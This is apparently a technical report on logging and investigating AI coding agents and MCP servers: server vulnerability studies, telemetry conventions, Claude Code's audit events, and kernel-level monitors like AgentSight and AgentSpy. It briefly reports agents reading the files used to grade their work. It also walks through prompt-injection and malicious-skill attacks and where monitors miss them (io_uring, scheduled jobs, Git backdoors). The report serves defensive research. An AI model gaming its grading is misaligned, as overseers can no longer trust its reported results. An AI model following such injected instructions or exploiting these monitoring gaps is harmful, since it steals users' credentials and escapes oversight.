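Studies from 2026 report very different rates of security flaws in MCP servers, largely because they sampled servers differently and looked for different flaws. Kraishan obtained source code for about two-thirds of the 21,643 servers listed in the official registry in August. An automated scan found serious weaknesses in 11.1% of those. After checking a sample by hand and adjusting for false alarms, Kraishan lowered the estimate to roughly 7.6%. Most of the affected servers were open to the network without proper authentication. A project's popularity on GitHub was a poor indicator of its safety.

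In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers using FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected devices. Of these servers, 40.55% required no authentication. Most of the open servers they looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program access to their accounts, and found at least one flaw in every one. They had started with 2,428 servers and excluded those they could not test, so the result may not apply to the rest.

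Samples of popular or hand-picked servers can make the ecosystem look better than it is. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of the tools on 400 randomly drawn servers lacked the optional safety labels, compared with 41.5% in a curated sample. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 published flaws by February, most of them serious, but a count like this doesn't show how common flaws are.

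These studies all measured weaknesses in servers, not how many servers were malicious. A vulnerable server usually has an honest operator and a fault that someone else could exploit. Researchers have documented far more malicious skills than malicious MCP servers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of MCP servers that are malicious.

### Why remote tools are harder to investigate

Even after the developer deleted postmark-mcp from npm, a victim could open the installed package and find the line that copied the emails. A remote server's code, however, never reaches the user's machine, and its operator can replace the code or shut the server down before an investigation begins. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched repeatedly for internet-facing MCP servers in July and confirmed 464 in one round. Three days later, 193 of them were missing from the results. Some may have been only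 temporarily unreachable, but an investigator who starts a week late could easily find the server gone.

The harness can record what it sent to a server and what came back, but only the server's operator can record what the server did in between, including where else it sent the data. The operator may have kept no records, may refuse to share them, or may be the attacker.

Even if the operator cooperates, someone has to match the records from the two sides. The July revision of the protocol removed its built-in session identifier, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. It also documented a way to pass trace identifiers between the two sides, which can be used to match the records if both sides log them.

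Many remote servers connect to a third party. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 acted on users' behalf at another service. If an agent uses such a server to change a project on GitHub, part of the evidence of that change is in GitHub's log.

### What to record for each tool call

Two servers can use the same name, so the harness should record the name along with the address it contacted, the version the server reports and, if the server is local, a hash of the installed package. It should also record the arguments and results of each tool call, so that investigators can see what left the organisation and what the model read. Finally, it should record an identifier for the credential it used, not the secret itself, so that investigators can search for the credential in other services' logs and cancel it.

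The remaining item is a hash of the tool's name, description and schema exactly as the model received them. A fresh copy from the server may differ from what the model received, because a harness may reuse a stored list for a while. An example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on caching uses five minutes.

Suppose a company approves a currency tool on 3 March, and its harness logs the following:

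| Date | Server version | Tool | Fingerprint | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March (approval) | 2.1.0 | convert_currency | 7c1e | – |
| 11 May | 2.1.0 | convert_currency | 7c1e | amount, currencies |
| 12 May | 2.1.0 | convert_currency | b209 | amount, currencies, notes |

The name and version are the same throughout, but the fingerprint changed between 11 and 12 May. An analyst compares the two descriptions and sees that the new one asks the model to copy the project's settings file into a "notes" argument. A search for b209 finds 14 sessions that used the changed tool, and the arguments show that three of them sent the file, so the company now knows which credentials to replace. The analyst can make this comparison only if the harness stored each description's text as well as its hash, since nobody can recover the text from the hash. The harness needs to store each distinct text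 only once.

*MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCP-Scan, a scanner that pins approved tools and checks their descriptions before the agent runs. That check would miss a server like the one in Deadbugz, which changed its descriptions mid-session, so the harness should compare fingerprints every time it receives a tool list.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that a tool still behaves the same way. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks and found that seven gave different responses even though their version numbers hadn't changed. This method can detect some changes that a fingerprint of the description would miss, but it could not have detected postmark-mcp's blind copies, because the server's replies to the agent didn't show them.

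## Recording a session from inside the agent program

The fields suggested above for MCP calls cover one call at a time. To reconstruct a whole session from the harness's records, an investigator also needs to know which request led to each call, what allowed it, and what the model had read by then.

### What to record

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They compared 16 logging methods by ten criteria, which cover where a method records, what it keeps and how it captures the information. Here are the criteria with examples based on the left-date session:

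| | Criterion | What the method has to capture | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Execution | Events linked together as one run | The request, the installation and the report of success |
| | Invocation | Individual model and tool calls | The call that ran npm |
| | Communication | Exchanges between agents or components | None here, but a request to an MCP server would count |
| What | Execution context | The agents involved, their state and how they relate | Which agent ran, and how far it had got with the task |
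| | Input and result | The content of requests and answers | "npm install left-date" and the text npm printed |
| | Runtime metadata | Times, amounts of text processed, costs | How long the installation took |
| | Reasoning | Plans or explanations the model gave | "The test needs a date package" |
| | Permission information | The permission that allowed the action | A rule that lets npm run without a question |
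| How | Integrated instrumentation | Records made by code inside the harness | The harness logs the command before running it |
| | Boundary interception | Records made at an outer boundary | A gateway or the operating system observes the call |

The "input and result" criterion requires a method to log the content of a tool call, not only its identifier, time and status. Logging which agent acted does not count as logging permission information.

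Most of the methods record the inputs, results and timings of individual calls well. They are less consistent in recording exchanges between agents, the model's reasons, and permissions. Wang and colleagues describe only three methods that record permissions. One puts a gateway between the agents and their outside tools, and links each action to information about who delegated it and with what authority. Permissions are easy to miss because a harness can capture a command and its output directly, but someone has to write extra code to attach the permission to the action.

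How a command was permitted matters in an investigation. Suppose the log shows only that the agent ran "npm install left-date". The developer may have clicked "yes" a second earlier, a rule saved months before may have allowed all npm commands, or someone may have switched off permission prompts for the whole session. Each case would call for a different fix. If the harness did not record how the command was permitted, investigators can only infer it later.

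Most methods also record only from inside the harness. The few that observe from outside can capture activity that the harness never handles, but they provide less information about the agent, so someone has to work out which session each event belongs to. Wang and colleagues found that only a few methods combine the two.

In a yes-or-no comparison of research methods, a method can meet a criterion and still keep too little information for an investigator. AgentTrace, one of the 16 methods, is an example.

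### Operational, cognitive and contextual records

AgentTrace is a Python package that adds logging to an agent without changes to the agent's own code. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide the records into three kinds:

- Operational records cover the agent program's own steps: which function ran, with what arguments, for how long, and whether it succeeded.
- Cognitive records cover the exchange with the model, including prompts, replies and any plans or reasoning in the replies.
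- Contextual records cover dealings with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files.

AgentTrace produces the operational records by replacing each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper, a function that logs a "start" event, runs the original function, and then logs either a "complete" event or an error. If a reply contains a marked passage of reasoning, the wrapper logs that passage separately as a cognitive record. All three kinds of record share the same basic fields, including a time, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an analyst can search them together.

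Wang and colleagues say that AgentTrace records arguments and return values, but in the published algorithm the wrapper stores only a summary of each. A summary may be enough to debug a program, but a summary of a tool call could easily omit the argument that an attacker had copied a settings file into.

The contextual records have a more serious gap. AgentTrace creates them by modifying common Python libraries while the agent runs, so that each web request or database query also produces a span. This captures only requests that the agent's own process makes through those libraries. The left-date script ran in a separate process, so its connection to 203.0.113.9 would not appear.

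The cognitive records are useful for tracing where an idea, such as a made-up package name, came from. But they contain the reasons the model wrote down, which may be incomplete or inaccurate.

AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that a logging failure never stops the agent. If AgentTrace can't send records to a remote system, it writes them to a local file. Most developers would want this, but an agent can then keep working for hours while the security team receives nothing. The paper describes the overhead as low without giving any measurements, and it does not test whether the records help anyone detect or investigate an attack.

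### How a trace connects one operation to the next

A trace is only useful if separate programs agree on which operation belongs to which task. They do this by passing identifiers along. In the left-date session, with short invented identifiers, it would go like this:

1. The developer's request arrives. The harness creates a trace identifier, 7d3e, and a first span, a1, which has no parent.
2. The harness calls the model and creates a span for the call, b1. This span has the same trace identifier and names a1 as its parent.
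3. The model asks for the npm command. The harness creates span b2 for the tool call, again with a1 as its parent, and span c2 beneath it for running the command.
4. The harness starts npm and hands it the trace identifier together with the identifier of the current span, c2.
5. If npm supported tracing, it would create a span of its own, with trace 7d3e and parent c2.
6. Each program sends its finished spans to a collector. The collector puts all the spans of trace 7d3e together and places each one under its parent, whatever order they arrived in.

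How to pass on the identifiers in step 4 depends on the receiving program. For shell commands, Claude Code uses an environment variable, a setting that a program passes to the programs it starts. Anthropic's telemetry documentation page, *Monitoring*, gives the variable's name as TRACEPARENT. A request to a web service can carry the same value in a "traceparent" header. For Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests, an MCP design document puts it in the request's "_meta" field. The format is a web standard called W3C Trace Context, in which a trace identifier has 32 characters and a span identifier has 16.

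All of this depends on programs cooperating in step 5. If a program doesn't read the identifiers or doesn't produce spans, it and everything it starts will be missing from the tree. Tracing was invented to help companies find slow or faulty parts of their own software, where they could add support wherever they needed it, but attackers have no reason to add it to malware.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

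OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for telemetry. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields, so that logs from different products are easier to search together. The older conventions dealt with things like web requests and databases, and Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that those fields have little meaning for a call to a language model. The project therefore wrote new ones for generative AI. The main spans are:

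| Span | What it covers | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | One run of an agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model |
| chat, or another model operation | One call to a model | Provider; model requested and model that answered; amount of text in and out; why the model stopped |
| execute_tool | One tool call | Tool's name, type and description; call identifier |
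| MCP client and server spans | One MCP operation, recorded by each side | Method, such as "tools/call"; session identifier; protocol version; address of any resource |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the first of these. The conversation identifier is particularly useful to an investigator because each request in a long session may produce a separate trace, and the identifier links those traces. The conventions call for it only when the software has one.

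OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls. The execute_tool span has no field for who approved the call or which rule allowed it, so a product can follow the conventions and still not record permissions. The span has a field for the tool's description, which would have helped in the earlier example of a currency tool whose description changed after approval. But a model may receive dozens of descriptions for tools it never calls, and any of those descriptions can contain hostile instructions. A separate field holds the complete list, but the conventions advise against filling it by default because of its size.

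OpenTelemetry defines a field for the session identifier in MCP spans, but the July revision of MCP dropped that identifier, so the field may be empty for newer connections.

#### Why prompts and results are left out

By default, the conventions do not capture prompts, model replies, tool arguments or tool results. OpenTelemetry's two main reasons are that this content is often very large and that it is sensitive. If a coding agent reads a customer database or a file of passwords, a full log would also contain that data. Storing so much text costs money, privacy law may restrict it, and the engineers who look after performance data may not be allowed to see what users typed.

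Organisations that do want the content can record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry suggests when the volume is manageable and privacy rules permit it, such as in testing. Alternatively, they can store the content elsewhere and put only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the content can then have its own access controls.

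The default is reasonable for diagnosing a slow agent but records too little for security work. With content switched off, the span for the left-date installation would show that the agent used its shell tool, when it did so, and whether an error occurred, but not the command "npm install left-date". A team that wants to investigate attacks has to turn on recording of at least the tool-call arguments, and then deal with the secrets that will end up in the log.

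#### A standard that is still changing

In June 2026 the project moved these conventions into their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now replaces the old overview page. The move changed little, but the conventions are unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release by 21 August.

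When a convention changes, OpenTelemetry tells existing products to keep producing the old version unless the user opts in to the new one, so several versions are in use at once. Claude Code, for example, records the model's provider in a field called "gen_ai.system", but the field's name in the conventions is "gen_ai.provider.name". A log search for "gen_ai.provider.name" would miss every model call Claude Code made. Claude Code also has its own names for spans, such as "claude_code.tool" instead of "execute_tool". A security team that collects logs from several agents should expect to translate between the names they use, and to check the translation after each update.

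A record that follows the conventions can also be incomplete. Boyu Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that agents' model requests can pass through. Such a gateway is well placed to record those requests, but Wang acknowledges that it can't give a complete trace of an agent, because tools that run on the developer's own machine never pass through it. In the left-date session, a gateway with content capture enabled would have recorded the model's request for the npm command and the text that came back, but not the command running.

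### What Claude Code records

Claude Code can export events, metrics and traces in OpenTelemetry format, and Anthropic recommends using the events for security audits. The export is off by default. A company can turn it on for all its developers through centrally managed settings and send the events directly to a SIEM.

One request from a developer typically produces at least five kinds of event:

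| Event | Contents with the export on and other settings unchanged | What further settings add |
|---|---|---|
| user_prompt | Length of the prompt | Text of the prompt |
| api_request | Model, duration, amount of text, estimated cost | – |
| assistant_response | Model, length of the reply | Text of the reply |
| tool_decision | Tool, whether Claude Code allowed the call, source of the decision | The command or other parameters |
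| tool_result | Tool, success or failure, duration, size of the input and result | The command and arguments |

All events from one developer prompt until the next share an identifier, "prompt.id". An analyst who finds a suspicious tool call can search for its "prompt.id" to find the request, model calls and other tool calls that belong with it. A second identifier, "tool_use_id", links the decision about a tool call to its result. Rejected calls produce a decision event but no result, so a search of results alone would miss an attack that the developer stopped.

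Each event has a sequence number, but the numbering starts again whenever Claude Code restarts. If a developer closes a session and resumes it, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using the sequence number only to order those with the same time.

The events also identify the developer, usually by email address and account. Claude Code has no account of its own, so an event for the npm command would carry the developer's name, as the machine's own logs might. But the event comes from Claude Code, which shows that an agent issued the command. Companies that reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud get only an installation identifier and a session identifier by default, and have to add the developer's identity themselves.

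Claude Code also logs when an MCP server connects or fails to connect, when someone installs a plugin, and when the agent uses a skill. By default, it hides the names of most outside servers, plugins and skills, which makes it hard to find out who used a malicious one.

#### How someone approved a tool call

Claude Code does better on permissions than most of the research methods. Each tool_decision event records whether the call went ahead and where the decision came from:

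- "user_temporary" means that the developer approved this call, or in some cases gave permission for the rest of the session.
- "user_permanent" means that the developer chose not to be asked again about calls like this one.
- "user_reject" and "user_abort" mean that the developer said no or dismissed the question.
- "hook" means that a hook decided, which is a check that the developer or company has set to run at certain points.
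- "config" means that Claude Code decided from its settings, without asking.

The last of these, "config", is the least informative because the event does not show which of several things applied: project settings, the developer's saved rules, company policy, command-line options, the current permission mode, approvals from earlier in the session, or tools that Claude Code always considers safe. For example, when a developer chooses "don't ask again" for npm commands in an interactive session in January, that choice produces one "user_permanent" event. If the agent installs left-date in March, the event has the source "config", and an investigator has to check January's logs or the settings file to find out why. Failed permission questions also appear as "config".

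Claude Code logs an event when its permission mode changes, including a switch to "bypassPermissions", the mode that skips permission prompts. Because the event records only changes, a session that starts in that mode might not produce one. A team that wants to know how often its agents run without asking permission should probably also check the settings on its machines.

#### The settings that are off by default

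With only the export turned on, the log of the left-date session would show that the agent used Bash, a tool that runs shell commands, that the call succeeded, and how long it took. The most useful additional setting for a security team is OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS, which adds the command, file paths, the names of MCP servers and tools, and the arguments of each call. Anthropic's example configuration for a SIEM turns it on.

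Even then, Claude Code cuts each argument at 512 characters and limits the total to about 4,000. It records shell commands in full in a separate field, so these limits mainly affect other tools. When the changed currency tool prompted the model to copy a settings file into its "notes" argument, this log would have shown that the argument contained something, but perhaps not which credentials were in the file.

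The OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT setting records the results of tool calls, but only in traces, a beta feature that must be turned on separately. The default limit is 60 kilobytes per result. Without the results, an investigator can't read the tampered test output or the Slack message that misled a model.

The most complete setting is OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES, which saves each request to the model and each reply. Each request includes the whole conversation so far and the tool descriptions as the model received them. Claude Code's ordinary MCP events include neither those descriptions nor a fingerprint of them. If Claude Code puts the requests in the events, it cuts each one at 60 kilobytes by default, which a long session will exceed. It can instead write them in full to files on the machine, which someone then has to collect. In both cases it removes the model's extended thinking, the reasoning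 the model writes before it answers.

Few companies will want to log full requests for every session, since each request repeats everything before it and may contain source code and passwords. A reasonable compromise might be to log tool details for all agents and full requests only for those that handle untrusted material.

Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the developer's machine, even if no one has configured the export. By default it deletes transcripts after 30 days, so an investigator who learns of a malicious package six weeks after the session may no longer have the best record of how the agent chose it. The transcript format can change with any release, so a tool that combines transcripts with exported events may stop working after an update.

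### How other products compare

Products differ in how far their traces reach. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the trace identifiers to the "_meta" field of each MCP tool call, as the protocol's design document describes. Docker's agent also uses this field and follows the OpenTelemetry names, according to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the reference page for its MCP tracing code. Claude Code puts the identifiers in a web header instead, so a server that reads only "_meta" would miss them. Anthropic describes this header only for servers that Claude Code contacts over the web, so a trace may stop at a server that runs on the developer's own machine.

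Server-side support is also uneven. Strands Agents' tracing covers only servers running in the same process as the agent. With version 1 of the MCP software, it works by altering the software's internal code, while version 2 passes on the identifiers without this. None of these arrangements makes a server report what it did. A company that runs its own MCP servers can get a continuous trace from prompt to database, but the developer of a server like postmark-mcp would have no reason to include its blind copies in the trace.

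OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code both shorten a conversation that has grown too long, which affects what an investigator can conclude from a log. Claude Code records an event each time, with the conversation's approximate size before and after. If a hostile message arrived before the shortening and the agent misbehaved afterward, the investigator can tell that the model was working from a shortened version, but the event does not include the shortened text. Codex stores its shortened version partly in encrypted form, as Bolin described, so it may be hard to interpret too.

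### The left-date session as a trace

The trace below shows the left-date session as a well-configured harness might record it. The identifiers and times are invented. The names of the agent, model and tool spans follow OpenTelemetry, and the two spans under the tool call follow Claude Code's layout.

```
Session 51c8, trace 7d3e

a1  invoke_agent               14:02:05.0   16.0 s
├── b1  chat                   14:02:05.1    4.3 s   asks for a tool call
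├── b2  execute_tool shell     14:02:09.4    7.6 s   "npm install left-date"
│   ├── c1  permission         14:02:09.4    0.0 s   accepted, source: config
│   └── c2  execution          14:02:09.4    7.6 s   success
└── b3  chat                   14:02:17.1    3.9 s   reports success to the user
```

An analyst can learn from this that the model asked for the installation in its first reply (b1). To find out where the name "left-date" came from, the analyst therefore needs only the first request to the model, if the harness saved it. The settings allowed the command, and nobody had to answer a question. The command ran for 7.6 seconds and finished without an error, and the agent then reported success.

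The install script does not appear in the record. During span c2 it started, opened the credentials file and connected to 203.0.113.9, but the harness received only npm's printed output and a signal that npm had finished normally. "Success" in c2 therefore means only that npm finished normally. Turning on every remaining setting would add npm's output and the whole conversation, but nothing about the file or the connection, because the harness never received that information.

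The trace identifier probably reached the script. When tracing is on, a harness like Claude Code passes it to npm in an environment variable, and npm would normally pass its environment on to the scripts it runs. But the script had no code to report a span and no address to send one to, because Claude Code withholds the collector's address and password from the programs it starts. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps the password out of the environment of any hostile script.

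The analyst can still use the trace to decide where to look next. The script acted between 14:02:09.4 and 14:02:17.0, in a process that descended from the npm command in c2. A record of the machine's processes and network connections during those 7.6 seconds could show what the trace is missing.

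## Recording what the machine and the network did

During the 7.6 seconds of span c2, the harness could record only that npm was running. The operating system's kernel could record more, because a program must send it a request, called a system call, to start another program, open a file or make a network connection. A log of system calls can cover every program on the machine, including malware with no built-in tracing.

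The kernel can record far more of an agent's activity than the developer sees. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a session in which a coding agent ran five commands in ten seconds. The developer saw one response, while the kernel recorded 64 program starts.

Recording from outside the agent also doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious skill. The agent's log shows one command that finished normally, but the system calls show a program opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an external server.

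### Operating-system records

On Linux, a common way to record system calls is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. A part of the kernel called the verifier first checks each program, and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use memory only in permitted ways. The administrator attaches the program to an event, such as the system call that opens a file, and the kernel runs the program whenever that event occurs. The program writes details such as the process, the file and the time to a buffer, where an ordinary program can collect them.

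Some details are available only when an action happens. For example, when a process reads from an open file, the system call identifies the file by a number. *ModelShield*, the monitoring system in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), saves the path when a process opens a file so that it can name the file in later records.

An older method, ptrace, constantly switches between the kernel and an outside monitoring program. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains that eBPF can add much less overhead because the monitoring code runs inside the kernel. In tests reported in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an eBPF recorder slowed a demanding series of process and file operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. Storage is a further burden, since a busy machine makes system calls constantly.

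A system-call log records a program's actions precisely but not their purpose. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) notes that a program's connections and writes are visible at the kernel level, but not whether it is sending an email or querying a database. Programs usually encrypt their traffic before it reaches the kernel, so the log can show an address and the amount of data but not the contents. If the work happens on a remote server, the log shows only the connection to it.

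A recorder can also miss local activity that it has no hooks for. The recorder that Cui and colleagues built does not cover memory-mapped files or io_uring, two alternatives to the usual system calls for reading and writing.

### Endpoint security software

Many companies already run security software on their employees' machines that records processes and their parents, command lines, some file activity and network connections. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes what its security product recorded on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. In one case, Claude Code started a shell, which started PowerShell through two other programs, and PowerShell decrypted the browser's saved credentials. Sophos concluded that this was almost certainly harmless browser automation. A log of tool calls might have included only the first command.

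Command lines can also fill a gap in the harness's log. Claude Code might not log an event if a session starts with permission prompts already off, but the option that turns them off can appear in the command line of a Claude process, where Sophos found it.

In another case, the endpoint record was the incomplete one. The coding agent Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to put a file in the Windows startup folder, where it would run at each login. Sophos had the names of both files but not the script's contents, so it couldn't tell what the script was for. The harness might have recorded the missing text.

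OpenAI (2026) uses endpoint alerts to detect unusual actions by Codex, then uses Codex's logs to help explain what the user asked for and what the agent was trying to do. In Microsoft Defender, analysts can search for agents and their MCP connections alongside process, file, network and cloud records.

Endpoint software can access data on the machine before it is encrypted and after it is decrypted, but most products don't record the contents of every connection, and none can record what happens to a request on somebody else's server. Many also record only selected file reads, because programs read files all the time. In the left-date session, such a product might record the connection but not the opening of the credentials file. A company should test which file reads a product records before relying on it. Endpoint software also raises false alarms, because some ordinary agent behaviour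 resembles an intruder's.

### Network and MCP gateways

A network gateway is a point that outgoing traffic has to pass through. It can record the destination, the time and the amount of data, and it can refuse a connection. OpenAI runs Codex behind such a proxy, which allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex can export the proxy's decisions with its other logs. If the left-date script had been behind such a proxy, the proxy would have recorded the attempt to reach 203.0.113.9 even if it had blocked the connection.

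Encryption hides the contents of network traffic from an ordinary gateway. Some companies install their own certificate on employees' machines so that the gateway can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This takes processing power, breaks some programs and exposes passwords to another system.

Recording only the destinations an agent connects to is often not enough. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent reach a payments service but doesn't control which payments it makes. An MCP gateway, which relays requests between agents and MCP servers, can record more because it handles the messages themselves. It can log the server, tool, arguments and result, as well as a trace identifier if the agent includes one.

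Neither kind of gateway would have exposed postmark-mcp's blind copies, because the server added them after receiving the request and sent them through Postmark, the expected destination. If a harness starts a local MCP server directly, the requests stay on the machine and bypass the gateway unless someone has configured the harness to use it. Because every relayed call depends on the gateway, a fault there can stop the agents' work.

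### Package proxies and registries

Companies with many developers often download packages through a proxy, a server that fetches them from the public registries and keeps copies. Its log can show which machine or account requested a package, when, and the exact version it received. Once investigators have identified left-date as malicious, they can search this log for other machines that downloaded it. The log can also include failed requests, such as those for invented package names.

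The proxy reads each request, so encryption in transit doesn't hide the package's name. But the log doesn't record whether the install script ran, and npm caches packages on each machine, so a repeated installation may not produce a new request. An agent that downloads code directly from GitHub may also bypass the proxy. These gaps are acceptable because downloads are much rarer than system calls, which keeps the log small and easy to search.

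The public registry's operators hold logs that could cover victims at many companies, but an outside investigator can usually see only the public download counts, which don't identify anyone.

### Cloud audit logs

A cloud audit log records requests to a company's cloud account, including the identity that made each one, the address it came from and the operation requested. The log is particularly important after credentials are stolen. If the attacker behind left-date used the stolen keys from another computer, the cloud provider could have a record of it even though the developer's machine would not.

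Encryption in transit doesn't prevent logging here either, because the provider has to read a request to carry it out. Gaps in the logs come mostly from settings and cost. Many services record changes to an account by default but charge extra to record each read of a stored file, so without the paid logging, a thief who only copies data may leave no record.

### AgentSight: linking model traffic to system activity

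The records so far show either what the model asked for or what the machine did. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tool that records both from outside the harness and links them:

1. Hooks on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic copy the agent's messages to and from the model in readable form.
2. eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and connections, keeping only those of the agent and its descendants.
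3. A separate program links each model reply to the system events that followed. It uses process ancestry, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching text, such as a file name that appears both in the reply and in a system call.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the behaviour fits the task.

The first step gets around encryption without a gateway, but someone has to find the right functions to hook. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex are built in three different ways, so a hook that works for one may not work for another.

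Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one attack. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and combined them into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score. Two other tests were about performance. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six coding agents delayed one another by locking the same files.

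The attack test shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The second model is also a weak point, because it may read the same hostile text that misled the first. Bühler and colleagues raise this objection to language models as judges in general.

Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 0.4% to the time for compiling a project, 3.4% for understanding one and 4.9% for writing code, an average of 2.9%. An agent's running time varies so much between attempts that three runs can't establish a difference this small. However, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar range, 1.7% to 4.5%, from a comparison with five runs per task.

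### AgentSpy: checking system calls against fixed rules

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't decode the model's traffic or link it to system activity. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, records what the agent and all its descendants do, and checks the system calls against fixed rules. The rules cover four kinds of behaviour:

- reading credentials
- changing files outside the agent's working folder
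- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- connecting to hosts that are not on a list for the task.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a collection of tasks with malicious skills. The attacks were data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. In each, the skill directed the agent to a harmful script. They ran Codex five times on each attack and five times on the same task without the malicious instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks. It raised no alerts in the 32 runs in which the agent did not carry out an attack.

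All four missed attacks were backdoors. In these, a script added an address to the settings of Git, the program that tracks changes to the project, so that the agent might later upload code there. The change was inside the working folder and made no network connection, so it broke no rule. AgentSpy caught every completed attack of the other four types but no backdoors, so its overall detection rate of 78% depends on which attacks the researchers chose. A special rule could flag the new address, but adding one is normal in some projects. AgentSpy raised no false alarms on harmless runs, but those runs took place in a controlled environment, and ordinary developers' machines are likely to produce more false alarms.

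System records can also expose unwanted behaviour that isn't an attack. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in six it had read the files used to grade its work.

Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy in twelve comparisons, each using ten monitored runs and ten unmonitored ones. In eight of the twelve, the typical run was faster with monitoring, which must be chance. The test could detect only large effects, and they calculate that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. AgentSpy probably slows runs somewhat, but a developer would be unlikely to notice.

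### Joining a tool call to the processes it caused

To investigate a tool call, an analyst has to find its processes in the system log. The system gives each process a number and records its parent's number, so the most direct way is to start at the harness and trace its descendants. Systems reuse these numbers after processes end, so the log should also record each process's start time.

Comparing timestamps narrows the search to events during the tool call. This works best when both records come from the same machine, because the clocks of a laptop and a gateway may differ by a few seconds.

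A shared identifier gives a more exact match. Pi, another coding agent, passes its session identifier to shell commands in an environment variable, much as Claude Code passes its trace identifier. A system recorder that saves each new process's environment could record the identifier even if the program doesn't use it. But environments often contain passwords, so the recorder should save only the variables it needs. Anthropic notes that, by default, Claude Code passes on the trace identifier only when it sends model requests directly to Anthropic. A company that uses its own gateway for those requests has to turn on this behavior.

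In the left-date session, a system recorder might produce the following tree. The process numbers, file names and times are invented.

```
4100  coding agent (harness)
└── 4188  bash -c "npm install left-date"        14:02:09.4
    └── 4190  npm install left-date              14:02:09.5
        └── 4231  sh -c "node setup.js"          14:02:13.1
            └── 4232  node setup.js              14:02:13.2
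                  opens ~/.cloud/credentials     14:02:13.6
                  connects to 203.0.113.9        14:02:13.9
```

The analyst can now join this tree to span c2, which covers the harness's execution of the npm command:

| Time | Source | Record | Link to span c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:09.4 | Harness | c2 begins | – |
| 14:02:09.4 | Operating system | Process 4188 starts | Child of the harness, same command, c2's identifier in its environment |
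| 14:02:11.0 | Package proxy | Download of left-date 1.0.3 | Same machine, package and time |
| 14:02:13.2 | Operating system | Process 4232 starts | Descendant of 4188 |
| 14:02:13.6 | Operating system | 4232 opens the credentials file | Same process |
| 14:02:13.9 | Operating system, network gateway | 4232 connects to 203.0.113.9 | Same process; the gateway has the same address and time |
| 14:02:17.0 | Harness | c2 ends with "success" | – |

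The install script opened the credentials file and connected to the outside address 0.3 seconds later. Suppose the gateway also recorded that the connection sent 3 kilobytes, and the file is 1 kilobyte. The script could have sent the whole file, but encryption hides the contents, so these records can't prove that it did. The company should still treat the credentials as stolen.

Process ancestry is essential for linking the script to the model's reply here. The script started 3.7 seconds after the reply, well outside AgentSight's time window. Matching text would not have helped either, because the reply didn't mention the credentials file or the address.

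### Background jobs

Process ancestry doesn't link an action to the agent when another program performs it later. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent writes a script, schedules it to run every hour, and exits. The system's scheduler later starts the script, which connects to the attacker. The new process descends from the scheduler, and the original tool call ended long before. A similar problem arises when an agent asks a running service, such as Docker, to start a program. Even an ordinary child process can lose its link to the agent if its parent exits, because the system then assigns it a new parent.

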